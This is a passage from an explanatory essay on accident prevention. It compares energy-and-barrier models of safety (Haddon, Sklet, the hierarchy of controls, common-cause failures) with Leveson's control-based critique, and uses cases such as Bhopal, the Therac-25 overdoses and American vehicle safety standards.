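| Principle | At the waterworks | Haddon's strategies | Effect on the worst release |
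|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Keep a 10 kg cylinder instead of a one-tonne drum | 2, reduce the amount | Bounds it |
| Substitute | Disinfect with bleach | 1, prevent creation of the old hazard; 7, change qualities, if the new one is milder | Bounds it for the substance removed |
| Moderate | Keep the chlorine cold, so that a spill evaporates slowly | 4, change the rate; 7, change qualities | Reduces it while the conditions hold |
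| Simplify | Fit fewer joints and valves | 3, prevent release, in part | Leaves it unchanged |

Minimising is the only principle that matches a single strategy exactly. Substitution is harder to match because its effect depends on the replacement. Bleach cannot burst out of a drum as a cloud of gas, but it gives off chlorine when mixed with acid, and delivery drivers have pumped one chemical into a tank of the other. Jensen treats substitution as one way of moderating a hazard and notes that the benefit can range from substantial to minimal. Moderation may depend on equipment, because cold chlorine stays cold only while the refrigeration runs.

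Simplifying has no real counterpart in Haddon's list. A plant with fewer valves has fewer places to leak and fewer chances for someone to turn the wrong handle, but its whole contents can still escape through the valves that remain. So an "inherently safer" design does not always limit the harm. The same is true of "inherent" barriers, which come from changing the design. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, takes from the safety literature the distinction between these and "add-on" barriers such as sprinklers. The examples of inherent barriers include a smaller inventory and a thicker vessel wall. A thicker wall makes a rupture less likely, but it does not reduce what comes out when the vessel ruptures.

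Minimising can also make accidents more frequent. If the waterworks uses ten tonnes of chlorine a year, it changes a one-tonne drum ten times. With 10 kg cylinders, somebody has to disconnect an empty one and connect a full one a thousand times, and each change could cause a small leak. The waterworks may well have more accidents than before, though none could release a tonne.

### What counts as a barrier

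Many industries can reduce their hazards only so far. An oil platform has to handle oil and gas in bulk, so its crew relies mostly on barriers for safety. Norway's petroleum regulator required companies to know which barriers they had and what each was for, but had not clearly defined "barrier". Sklet, an engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, surveyed how different industries used the word and found no common definition. He proposed counting as a safety barrier anything, whether a physical object or not, that people have planned in order to prevent, control or mitigate an accident or other unwanted event.

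Of the three verbs, *prevent* means to make a hazardous event less likely, *control* means to limit how far the event spreads or how long it lasts so that it does not escalate, and *mitigate* means to reduce its effects. Sklet illustrates them with a gas leak on a platform. Inspectors look for corrosion before a pipe gives way, and a leak test checks that workers have fitted a joint correctly. If gas escapes anyway, a shutdown system limits the size of the release, and disconnecting electrical equipment keeps the gas from igniting. If it does ignite, water sprays fight the fire and the crew has escape routes.

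Whether a measure counts as prevention or control depends on which event one starts from. A device that shuts down a process when the pressure rises too high prevents a release, but it only controls the overpressure, which has already happened. The word "prevention" alone therefore does not show whether a measure limits harm.

Sklet also separates barriers from what he calls "risk influencing factors", which affect how well barriers work, such as how often someone tests the gas detectors or how competent an inspector is. Without this distinction, almost anything could count as a barrier, and some definitions are that broad. For example, a US Department of Energy handbook (DOE 2006) counts supervision, knowledge and skills as barriers.

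Safety engineers use "passive" and "active" differently from Haddon. For Haddon, a fire sprinkler is passive because the people it protects do not have to do anything. In Sklet's scheme it is active because it has to respond to the fire, while a fire wall is passive because it works just by being there. An active barrier usually has a sensor, something or someone that decides, and a device that acts, and all three have to work. If each fails once in 300 demands, the barrier fails about once in 100.

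Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who has also criticised the view of accidents as simple chains of events, sorted barriers by how they work. Sklet gives his four types:

- *material* barriers physically stop something, as a wall or a railing does;
- *functional* barriers set a condition that must be met first, as a lock does;
- *symbolic* barriers, such as signs and signals, work only if someone interprets them and responds;
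- *incorporeal* barriers, such as rules, are not physically present at all and depend on what people know.

A wall can limit harm up to its own strength. A lock that keeps a hoist from lifting above half a metre can limit the energy of a fall for as long as the lock works. A sign or a rule doesn't change the energy, so a person who ignores it is exposed to all of it. Johnson made a rougher distinction for the same purpose, between "energy barriers" and "paper barriers" such as policies and procedures, as Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell recount in *What is a safety ‘control’?* (2026).

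No single barrier is perfect, so engineers use several, which the nuclear industry calls defence in depth. James Reason, a British psychologist, compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which in his account keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from a mistake made on the spot, such as cutting into a live cable. Others were created years earlier. The Safety Institute of Australia repeats Reason's example of a fatal 1992 derailment in Ontario, which went back to a 1916 decision to lay the track over a beaver dam. Barriers also decay without maintenance, as machines wear out, workers find short cuts, and people forget why a rule exists.

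The *bow-tie diagram*, which became common in the process industries in the 1990s, shows these ideas on one page. The critical event, such as "chlorine escapes from the drum", goes in the middle. Its possible causes, such as a dropped drum, a corroded valve or a nearby fire, go on the left, and its possible consequences, such as poisoned workers or neighbours, go on the right. Lines connect each cause to the event and the event to each consequence, and the analyst draws the barriers across these lines. Each critical event needs its own bow-tie.

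The left side of the diagram is likelihood reduction. Most barriers on the right side limit the harm only if they work, so they do not bound the consequences, even though they appear to. A scrubber that fails to start, for example, lets the whole cloud through. Barriers on five different lines may all depend on the same tired operator, but the diagram shows them as five separate barriers. The diagram also looks the same whether the drum holds ten kilograms or a tonne, unless someone has written the amount in the middle.

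### When barriers fail together

Suppose the waterworks has two barriers against a release of chlorine, and each fails once in 100 demands. A *demand* is an occasion on which the barrier has to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000. This multiplication is the main attraction of adding barriers: two mediocre devices seem to make a very good one.

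Now suppose that 5 per cent of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables the other barrier as well, such as a power cut, a flood, or a technician who wires both of them wrongly on the same afternoon. Write *p* for the chance that one barrier fails and *β* for the shared fraction. Both barriers can fail through the shared cause, with probability *βp*, or separately, with probability ((1 − *β*)*p*)². Adding the two gives a good approximation:

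0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.00059

This is about once in 1,700, nearly six times the rate in the first calculation. The shared cause produces most of the double failures, although it accounts for only one in twenty of each barrier's failures.

A third barrier with the same failure rate hardly helps if the shared cause disables it too:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
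|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |

At 5 per cent, adding more barriers of this kind cannot make total failure rarer than once in 2,000, because the shared cause alone defeats them all that often. A barrier that works on a different principle, such as a wall that needs neither power nor wiring, might survive the shared cause and would be far more useful.

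The shared fraction is difficult to check because a plant that faces one demand a year would wait about 1,700 years, on average, to see both barriers fail. Analysts therefore rely on general experience from other plants, and often assume between 1 and 10 per cent. Across that range, the estimated probability that both barriers fail changes by a factor of more than five. Two of the definitions in Sklet's survey, one from a chemical engineers' body and one from an international standard, require a protection layer to be independent. That is sensible, but layers classed as independent can still fail from a shared cause.

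The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had a refrigeration unit to cool its tanks of methyl isocyanate, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. In December 1984, water got into a tank that held about 40 tonnes, the contents overheated, and the gas killed thousands of people. Managers had shut off the refrigeration months earlier, the scrubber was on standby, and workers had removed a corroded length of the pipe to the flare. The plant was losing money, had stopped making the chemical and had cut back on maintenance. An analyst who treated the three barriers as independent would have thought it almost impossible for all three to be out of action at once.

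Kletz's comment on Bhopal was about the tank of methyl isocyanate, an intermediate that the plant stored because this was convenient. Had the plant used the chemical as fast as it made it, only a small amount could have leaked, even with all three barriers out of action.

The same reasoning applies to the waterworks. If it keeps only one 10 kg cylinder of chlorine, no combination of barrier failures can release more than 10 kg. This limit doesn't depend on estimates of a failure rate or a shared fraction. The next table compares the options for one demand, assuming that a release empties the container.

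| Stock | Barriers | Chance of release | Most that can escape | Average release per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Two, fully independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 kg | 0.1 kg |
| 1 tonne | Two, 5% shared causes | 1 in 1,700 | 1,000 kg | 0.6 kg |
| 10 kg | None | Certain | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| 10 kg | Two, 5% shared causes | 1 in 1,700 | 10 kg | 0.006 kg |

Two imperfect barriers around a tonne of chlorine do better on average than a 10 kg cylinder with no barriers, but only the smaller stock makes it impossible for a whole tonne to escape. A small stock can also be kept behind barriers, so there is seldom a reason to choose only one measure.

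Limiting the amount of chlorine only partly limits the harm. American authorities treat air with ten parts of chlorine per million as immediately dangerous. Mixed evenly, 10 kg could bring a dome of air about 55 metres in radius to that level, and a tonne could fill a dome of about 250 metres. Chlorine is heavier than air, so a real release would spread further along the ground. A 10 kg cylinder could still kill a worker standing next to it, but it is much less likely than a tonne to poison a town.

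The limit also fails if the cylinder is not isolated. A fire in a shed holding ten cylinders could release all 100 kg, and a cylinder connected to a supply pipe refills as it leaks. The analysis should also continue past the first release. Primatech, a consultancy that teaches a current version of the method, advises analysts to keep going wherever a small loss of control could set off a larger one.

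### The hierarchy of controls

Most workplaces use a much simpler scheme than any of these. The *hierarchy of controls* ranks measures from best to worst:

1. elimination, or removing the hazard;
2. substitution, or replacing it with something less dangerous;
3. engineering controls, such as guards and enclosures;
4. administrative controls, such as training and procedures;
5. personal protective equipment, such as hard hats and earplugs.

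Regulators in the United States and Britain recommend the hierarchy of controls, and many standards include it. It is older than Haddon's list. Raheemy and colleagues trace it to occupational hygiene and find an early written form in a 1955 National Safety Council manual: eliminate the hazard, otherwise guard it at its source, and otherwise protect the worker. The Safety Institute of Australia also dates it to the 1950s but writes that early versions did not include elimination. The two accounts may refer to different documents.

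Versions of the hierarchy still differ. An American standard has six levels instead of five and places warnings above other administrative controls. Raheemy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ralph Barnett that found 21 versions in 66 publications, though elsewhere their review gives the count as more than 66 versions. Barnett concluded that the rankings came from consensus or speculation and that nobody had justified the order with research.

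That criticism matters more for some levels than for others. No trial is needed to show that removing a machine prevents it from crushing anyone. But whether guards always do better than training, or training better than earplugs, depends on how people and equipment behave, and the ranking could be wrong in a given workplace. Jensen objects to ranking all the measures in a single list. He would keep only three priorities: eliminate the hazard, then use engineering, then use administrative methods. He would treat the options within each as equals. In a noisy room, for example, a warning sign protects nobody by itself. Workers also need earplugs close at hand, training in how to wear them and a rule that someone enforces, so ranking these measures against one another makes little sense.

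A control's rank in the hierarchy is also a poor guide to the worst case, because an interlock that can fail and a tank too small to hold a dangerous amount may both count as engineering controls.

### What the 2026 review found

Raheemy and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder wanted to learn what safety researchers mean by a "control". They searched six databases and the websites of four safety bodies for English-language work on measures against workplace accidents. One reviewer did most of the screening, and made consistent decisions when rescreening a sample of 161 records three weeks later. A second reviewer broadly agreed with those decisions, though the team did not measure the agreement. The team built its search terms around the word "control", so it may have missed work that used other words for the same thing.

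They found no agreed definition of "barrier". Some authors use "control" and "barrier" as synonyms, some treat barriers as one kind of control, and others reserve "barrier" for physical objects. Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors has tried to clarify the terms. It calls a control a "barrier" if it is robust and reliable enough to be a main line of protection, and a "safeguard" if it only supports one. But the institute gives no threshold for robustness or reliability, so two companies could classify the same measure differently.

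The review's best example is the permit-to-work, a form a supervisor signs before a dangerous job can start. Under one scheme it is a paper barrier, under another a minor safeguard, and under a third a soft defence. Schemes that list only "critical controls" leave it out. The label matters because a company that counts the permit as a barrier may decide it does not need another.

There was also little evidence about how well controls work. Many studies attribute accidents to missing or inadequate controls, but the usual test of adequacy is whether the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which is a matter of judgement. The review also cites work from 2022 that found no published study of whether the controls against fatal risks in construction were reliable or sufficient.

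Raheemy and colleagues identify four features that recur in descriptions of a control: it is chosen for a specific hazard, it acts directly on the hazardous energy, others can verify that it is present and working, and it still works when people make mistakes. A bolted guard over a rotating shaft has all four features, while a permit has at most two. The list would make a good test, but it is not a neutral summary of the field. Hallowell had already defined "direct controls", safeguards against high-energy hazards, in much the same terms, and Raheemy and colleagues recommend that concept as a way forward. Requiring a control to act on energy also excludes many measures by definition. They put psychological, cyber and AI risks outside the scope of their review because measures against those risks act on information, decisions and the organisation of work.

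### Counting barriers

People often argue that a disaster is very unlikely because a plant has, say, five barriers. Suppose the waterworks argues this about overpressure in its chlorine drum. It lists trained operators, a permit-to-work, a pressure alarm, an operator who responds to the alarm, and an automatic valve. It assumes that each fails once in ten demands. Multiplying the five probabilities gives one failure in 100,000 demands.

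By Sklet's definitions, training is not a barrier. It influences how well the operator responds, and the list already includes the operator. The permit may prevent some botched repairs, but it does nothing about an overpressure that has already begun. The alarm and the operator are two parts of one barrier, since an alarm relieves no pressure and the operator does not know about the problem until it sounds. If each part fails once in ten times, the pair fails 19 times in 100. That leaves this pair and the automatic valve, and they fail together with probability

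0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019

or about once in 53 demands. The estimate has become almost 2,000 times worse, although nothing in the plant has changed. And this still assumes that the alarm and the valve are independent. If both take their reading from the same pressure gauge, a stuck gauge defeats them together.

The waterworks could rightly answer that 53 is as uncertain as 100,000, since the failure rates behind it are guesses. That is a reason not to rest the argument on the count alone. The waterworks could make a more convincing case by listing the hazard each barrier acts on, who tests the barrier and how often, and what the barriers have in common, such as their power supply, sensors and maintenance staff. It could also state how much chlorine can escape if every barrier fails, which an inspector can check by weighing the drum.

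## The objection that accidents are failures of control, not of energy

Systems theorists think a theory of accidents should begin with questions such as why the hoist's brake had worn down and why nobody had ordered a hood for the valve. The weight of the chlorine drum does not explain either of these.

The best known of them is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), who wrote that the most common accident models assume an uncontrolled release of energy or an interference with its normal flow. Her work, and that of other critics such as Sidney Dekker, contains four separate objections:

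- energy models leave out losses in which no energy does the damage;
- they describe the injury but not why people lost control;
- chains of barriers miss harm from components that each work as designed;
- software acts through commands and information, so its hazards do not show up in a list of energy sources.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Its basic unit is the *constraint*, a condition that the system must always meet, such as "the pressure in the drum stays below its limit". A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, enforces the constraint by sending commands and receiving feedback. It chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the system's current state. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, for example because nobody set the constraint, the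 feedback never arrived or the process model was wrong.

The same loop repeats at higher levels, where managers control how operators work and regulators control companies. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber ring failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket and hot gas escaped. An energy analysis would identify the gas and the failed seal. Leveson also asks why the design did not contain the gas, and why managers did not act on ring damage from earlier flights or engineers' worries about cold weather.

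### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, is a good test of the objections because energy did the damage and a wrong command released it. Eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into position. Electron treatment was supposed to use a weak beam and no target, and the strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in place.

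On 21 March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads of electrons. (A rad is a dose of radiation equal to a hundredth of a joule per kilogram.) The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e". She was experienced and made the correction quickly, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. That part of the program did not register the correction, but another part did and moved the turntable. The screen showed "beam ready" with the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons.

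When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose. She pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

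The overdose delivered little energy. A dose of 25,000 rads is 250 joules per kilogram, which would warm the tissue by less than a tenth of a degree. Radiation injures by breaking up molecules, so its injury threshold is far lower than that of heat. Anyone who knew this threshold would have ranked the beam first among the energy sources without having to understand the software, though a ranking by joules alone would have put it near the bottom.

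The manufacturer's own safety analysis, in 1983, left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the number.

### What a limit on the beam would have changed

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same error in its software. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and then to the bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. Leveson and Turner explain that the bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. The designers of the Therac-25 had left most of that protection to the software.

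After the Tyler accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demanded a plan of correction. One item was a circuit that would measure every pulse of the beam and shut the beam off after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the software did. Until then, a shutdown required three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. If the machine fired 100 pulses a second and delivered 25,000 rads in those 0.3 seconds, each of the 30 pulses carried about 830 rads. Stopping after the first pulse would still have given the patient more than four times the prescribed dose, but a thirtieth of the actual dose.

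Before anyone had installed the circuit, a different bug caused another overdose, at Yakima in Washington State in January 1987. The software added one to a counter each time it ran its set-up routine, and skipped a safety check if the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

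| Fault | Correcting the Tyler bug | Independent limit on each pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Fast editing, as at Tyler | Prevents the overdose | Stops it after one pulse |
| Counter returns to zero, as at Yakima | No effect | Stops it after one pulse |
| A bug nobody has found, giving too strong a beam | No effect | Stops it after one pulse |
| Any fault that gives too small a dose | No effect | No effect |

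A manager at the manufacturer told the FDA that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima accident. He had an interest in saying so, and the company had claimed after an earlier overdose to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. But his claim is plausible for the circuit, because the circuit did not depend on which bug had turned up the beam. The FDA's Ed Miller could not be certain that anyone had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but he too was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

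The circuit could still fail, because it took its readings from chambers that a very strong beam could overload. FDA staff had asked for a warning when that happened. A stricter limit would have been an electron-only machine with a source too weak to make X-rays. But one attraction of the Therac-25 was that it did both jobs. Clinics would have needed a second machine for X-rays, and that machine would still have needed the strong beam.

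An upper limit on dose also doesn't protect a patient who gets too little radiation. Therac-25 users complained of faults that cut doses by 10 to 30 per cent, which could leave a tumour alive. Preventing this kind of harm requires the machine to deliver the right dose, which is a problem of control.

### Losses without a transfer of energy

Leveson pointed out in 2004 that lost or incorrect information can cause physical, scientific and financial losses. If a bank's computer pays a million dollars to the wrong person, no energy worth tracing has reached anybody. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) counts losses of equipment, money, information and whole missions as accidents. Her list of new hazards no longer mentions energy and instead gives toxic chemicals, drug side effects and antibiotic-resistant microbes. These are weaker examples against Haddon because the later version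 of his ten strategies covers poisons and germs.

Defenders of the energy model can reply that Gibson and Haddon set out to explain injuries, and that an explanation of injuries is not wrong because it fails to explain a mistaken payment. This is fair, but it concedes that the model does not cover every kind of loss. The model applies only when somebody can identify a harmful agent, and many losses through information have no obvious one.

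Occupational safety has run into the same limit. The Safety Institute of Australia accepts that the hierarchy of controls works reasonably well for separate physical risks, such as machinery or hazardous chemicals, but finds it unsuited to some others, particularly psychosocial risks such as bullying and overwork. An employer can enclose a noisy machine, and noise damages hearing above a certain level. An employee who breaks down from overwork may have had tight deadlines, a hostile manager and too few colleagues, none of which would have been harmful alone. The employer can still remove a cause, for example by hiring more people, but there is no single source to enclose and no agreed level of exposure to stay below.

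### Why people lost control

In 1995 an American Airlines jet was approaching Cali in Colombia when a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, intending to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer, "R" stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the crash, all consistent with the facts. They include the captain's hurry, a chart that used a different code from the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation data. An energy analysis would add that the aircraft hit a mountain at high speed, but that would not help anyone prevent another crash.

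Dekker, a researcher in human factors, has a similar complaint about barriers. His paper *Why we need new accident models* examines Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism that moved part of the tail wore out. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 9,550. Each change was small, seemed reasonable to the people who made it and followed a period without problems. Dekker calls this "drift into failure" and argues that models with layers of defence can show the holes in those layers after a crash but not how the holes formed.

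The case does not fully fit Dekker's account of normal people doing normal work. The recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing even when it was last due, so ordinary poor maintenance may also have contributed. But drift explains how the schedule came to leave so little margin for a missed greasing.

Defenders of the energy model reply that it explains damage and was never a theory of why people lose control. Haddon argued that preventing injuries does not require such a theory. Leveson herself makes the same point in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), which observes that a shipowner can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery supports the defenders. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* lists many causes, including a control board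 that gave operators inaccurate information, a relief system not designed for a large release of liquid, and trailers that stood too close to the process unit. The 15 people who died were in or near those trailers. Moving the trailers would have protected them even if nobody had understood why the operators overfilled a tower.

This reply works only when people can reduce the energy or keep away from it. A 60-tonne airliner cruising at 9,500 metres and 230 metres per second has about seven billion joules of energy, and its passengers have to be on board. Any limit on that energy low enough to make a crash survivable would make the airliner useless, so airline safety depends almost entirely on keeping control. In such cases, the critics are right to look at maintenance schedules and navigation codes first.

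Limits can also loosen over time. A refinery manager may set a safe distance for trailers, and a contractor may later park one closer to shorten the walk. A waterworks that keeps 10 kg cylinders may switch to larger ones when the supplier offers a discount. Keeping a limit in place for twenty years requires some understanding of how organisations change.

### When every part works as designed

Kletz described an accident at a chemical reactor in England that Leveson uses to show why reliable parts are not enough for safety. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. It was programmed to leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it responded as programmed. The signal happened to arrive just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the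 computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the air.

No component failed. The computer followed its instructions and the valve opened when it should. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*. Adding a second computer with the same instructions would not have prevented it, and extra parts can create new problems. One experimental NASA aircraft carried two versions of its control software, each as a backup for the other. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

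This is a strong argument against judging a plant by the reliability of its barriers, but a weaker argument against limiting the energy or the poison. A reactor with half the contents could have released at most half as much, and a closed tank beyond the relief valve could have caught the release. Neither measure requires anyone to foresee how a gearbox and a catalyst might combine to cause an accident.

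Leveson often recommends the same things as Haddon. She and her colleagues rank extra safety devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and removing hazards among the best. She points out in her 2011 book that the surest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion is to not build the bomb, an example of Haddon's first strategy. She also notes in the book that a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does.

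Limiting energy would not prevent some losses from interactions. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, its software treated the resulting signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still descending. A safe landing required the engines to keep running, so limiting their energy would not have saved the mission.

Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, treat the two approaches as complementary. Norway's oil industry relies mainly on energy and barriers, and they use Leveson's control loop to look for ways that a barrier might fail. One example is the blowout preventer, a set of valves that can seal an oil well in an emergency. A widely used industry guideline gives its expected failure rate as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands. The device brought the well under control in only six of 11 cases in which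 crews on deep-water rigs activated it.

Eleven cases is a small sample, but chance is a poor explanation for so many failures. If the true failure rate were one in 100 and the cases were independent, five or more failures would occur in about one of every 23 million sets of 11. Real emergencies were probably harder on the equipment than the conditions on which the guideline was based. The critics therefore have good reason to ask whether a barrier will work when needed.

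### Commands that release energy

The parts of a purely mechanical machine limit what it can do. Software removes many of those limits, which makes it useful but also allows behaviour that its designers never considered. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". She also finds it pointless to include a box marked "software fails" in a diagram of possible causes, because in most software accidents the program is doing what its engineers intended.

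When software controls a machine, however, the hazard still appears in an energy trace, at the point where the machine can hurt someone. The Therac-25's beam was dangerous whichever line of code turned it on. The trace does not show which combination of commands will cause harm, so engineers need something like Leveson's method to look for it. If the software only produces information or moves money, there may be no energy to trace, and the fourth objection becomes the same as the first.

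Software can also weaken a limit that used to be physical, as happened when the Therac-25 lost the protective circuits of the Therac-20. An analyst who finds a limit on energy therefore has to check whether it exists only in code. Hollnagel warns, and the Safety Institute of Australia repeats, that replacing workers with automation brings different risks that the original assessment did not cover, even though it may look like eliminating a hazard.

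The critics disagree about what should replace the older models. Routledge's summary of Hollnagel's *Barriers and Accident Prevention* recommends combining barriers with continuous monitoring of the system's performance. Hollnagel later contrasted conventional safety work, which he called "Safety-I", with a newer approach, "Safety-II". Leveson (2020) replied in *Safety III* that his description of conventional work had little or no resemblance to what safety engineers had done for at least 70 years.

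STAMP can include energy limits. "No pulse may exceed this strength" is a safety constraint in Leveson's sense, and the Therac-25's new circuit was a way to enforce it. An analyst using STAMP would also ask who can override the limit and what they know when they do. The plan after the Tyler accidents addressed the first question by letting only administrative staff reset the circuit once it had shut off the beam. An operator who saw a report of too small a dose could therefore no longer just press a key and fire again.

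## Tests of the model on roads and at work, 1974 to 2026

Supporters of the energy model and of Leveson's model can both explain a single accident after it has happened, so case histories cannot show how much limiting energy helps. Records of many injuries might, and the longest run of them comes from American roads, where officials and carmakers have tried advice, compulsion and redesigned cars since the 1960s.

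### Advice and compulsion

By the early 1970s new American cars had seat belts, but most drivers did not wear them. Leon Robertson, Haddon and several colleagues tested whether advertising could change this in an experiment published in 1974. They used a cable television system built for market research, which could send different advertisements to two groups of households in the same town. For nine months one group saw messages promoting seat belts and the other did not. Observers by the road recorded drivers' belt use and number plates so the researchers could match each car to a household. The messages had no measurable effect on belt use.

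The comparison group makes the experiment much better evidence than a count before and after a campaign. But it covered one campaign in one town, and Haddon had long argued that such campaigns do little. The experiment also tested only advertising, and drivers who ignore an advertisement may still respond to a law or a device.

Carmakers fitted their 1974 models with a starter interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. About half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with about a quarter of other drivers. Many of the rest got around the interlock, for example by leaving the belt buckled behind them. The public hated the interlock, and before the end of 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it.

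### Counting people who did not die

Death records don't include the people whom seat belts saved, so Kahane (2004), in *Lives Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, estimated how many were saved from the number who died. Kahane worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards. The agency had already calculated the percentage of deaths that each safety technology prevents by comparing crashes of cars built just before and just after a model received it.

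Kahane's example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology and no belts or airbags.

| Technology added | Reduction in deaths | Drivers killed | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | – |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Lap and shoulder belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Airbag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

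The model runs this in reverse. If the records show 381 deaths of belted drivers in cars with all three technologies, the number who would have died without them is

381 / (0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747) ≈ 1,000

so the three together saved 619 lives. The total does not depend on the order in which the model removes them, but each technology's share does. With the same percentages applied in the opposite order, the airbag would get credit for 253 lives instead of 129.

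These percentages also allow a rough estimate of the interlock's effect. If belted and unbelted drivers crash equally often, raising belt use from a quarter to half would cut deaths in such crashes by about 12 per cent. The steering column achieved the same reduction without requiring drivers to fasten anything, and they had no reason to disable it.

Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 328,551 lives across all types of crash from 1960 to 2002. The estimated yearly number rose from 115 in 1960 to 24,561 in 2002. Over the same period, annual deaths of people in cars and light trucks rose only from 28,183 to 32,737, although people were driving far more. Kahane also estimated that 57,242 would have died in 2002 if vehicles had still had 1960 technology and nobody had worn seat belts.

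Limiting the harm in a crash saved nearly all of these lives. Better brakes and reflective tape on trailers, which prevent crashes, saved 697 of the lives in 2002, or about 3 per cent. NHTSA later estimated the total for 1960 to 2012 at 613,501 lives. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), technologies that protect people during a crash saved 561,460 of those, or 92 per cent.

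Haddon's supporters cannot use Kahane's total to show that changing cars did more good than changing drivers, because he left out campaigns against drunk driving and improvements to roads. His estimate also comes from the agency that wrote the standards, and he assumed that each technology's percentage stays about the same for decades.

Seat belts complicate the comparison further because they are an active measure: somebody has to fasten them. They accounted for 14,570 of the 24,561 lives that the technologies saved in 2002. Between 1978 and 1983 the number of lives belts saved stayed between about 4,000 and 4,500 a year, because fewer people were wearing the belts that their cars already had. It then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,265 in 1988, and Kahane attributes most of that rise to state laws that made belts compulsory. The change in behaviour saved thousands of lives a year, but it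 took laws to bring it about, and it worked because belts reduce the force on the people wearing them.

A law can also require the limit to be set in the factory, so that it does not depend on what each person does. From 1983 Washington State required manufacturers to set new water heaters at 49°C, a temperature at which water takes minutes to cause a deep burn. The paediatrician Kenneth Feldman and his colleagues found that the average temperature of tap water in Seattle homes fell from 61°C in 1977 to 50°C in 1988. Few households had turned their heaters back up, and fewer children suffered serious burns from tap water. The study had no comparison state, and publicity about scalds may have helped, so the law may not account for all of the improvement.

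Vehicle safety standards have also been worth their cost. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019 and cost roughly a trillion dollars. That is about $1.2 million per death prevented, without counting the 49 million injuries prevented. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) produced the cost analysis, also for NHTSA. An outside estimate might differ, but it would have to differ enormously to change the conclusion.

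### Airbags that killed children

An airbag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second, before the person reaches the dashboard, so it comes out fast enough to kill somebody who is too close. American rules made this worse by requiring a bag that could protect a grown man without a seat belt in a crash at 30 miles an hour. Investigators have attributed the deaths of 169 children to American airbags. Some were babies in rear-facing seats directly in front of the bag. Others were not wearing belts and had slid forward as the driver braked.

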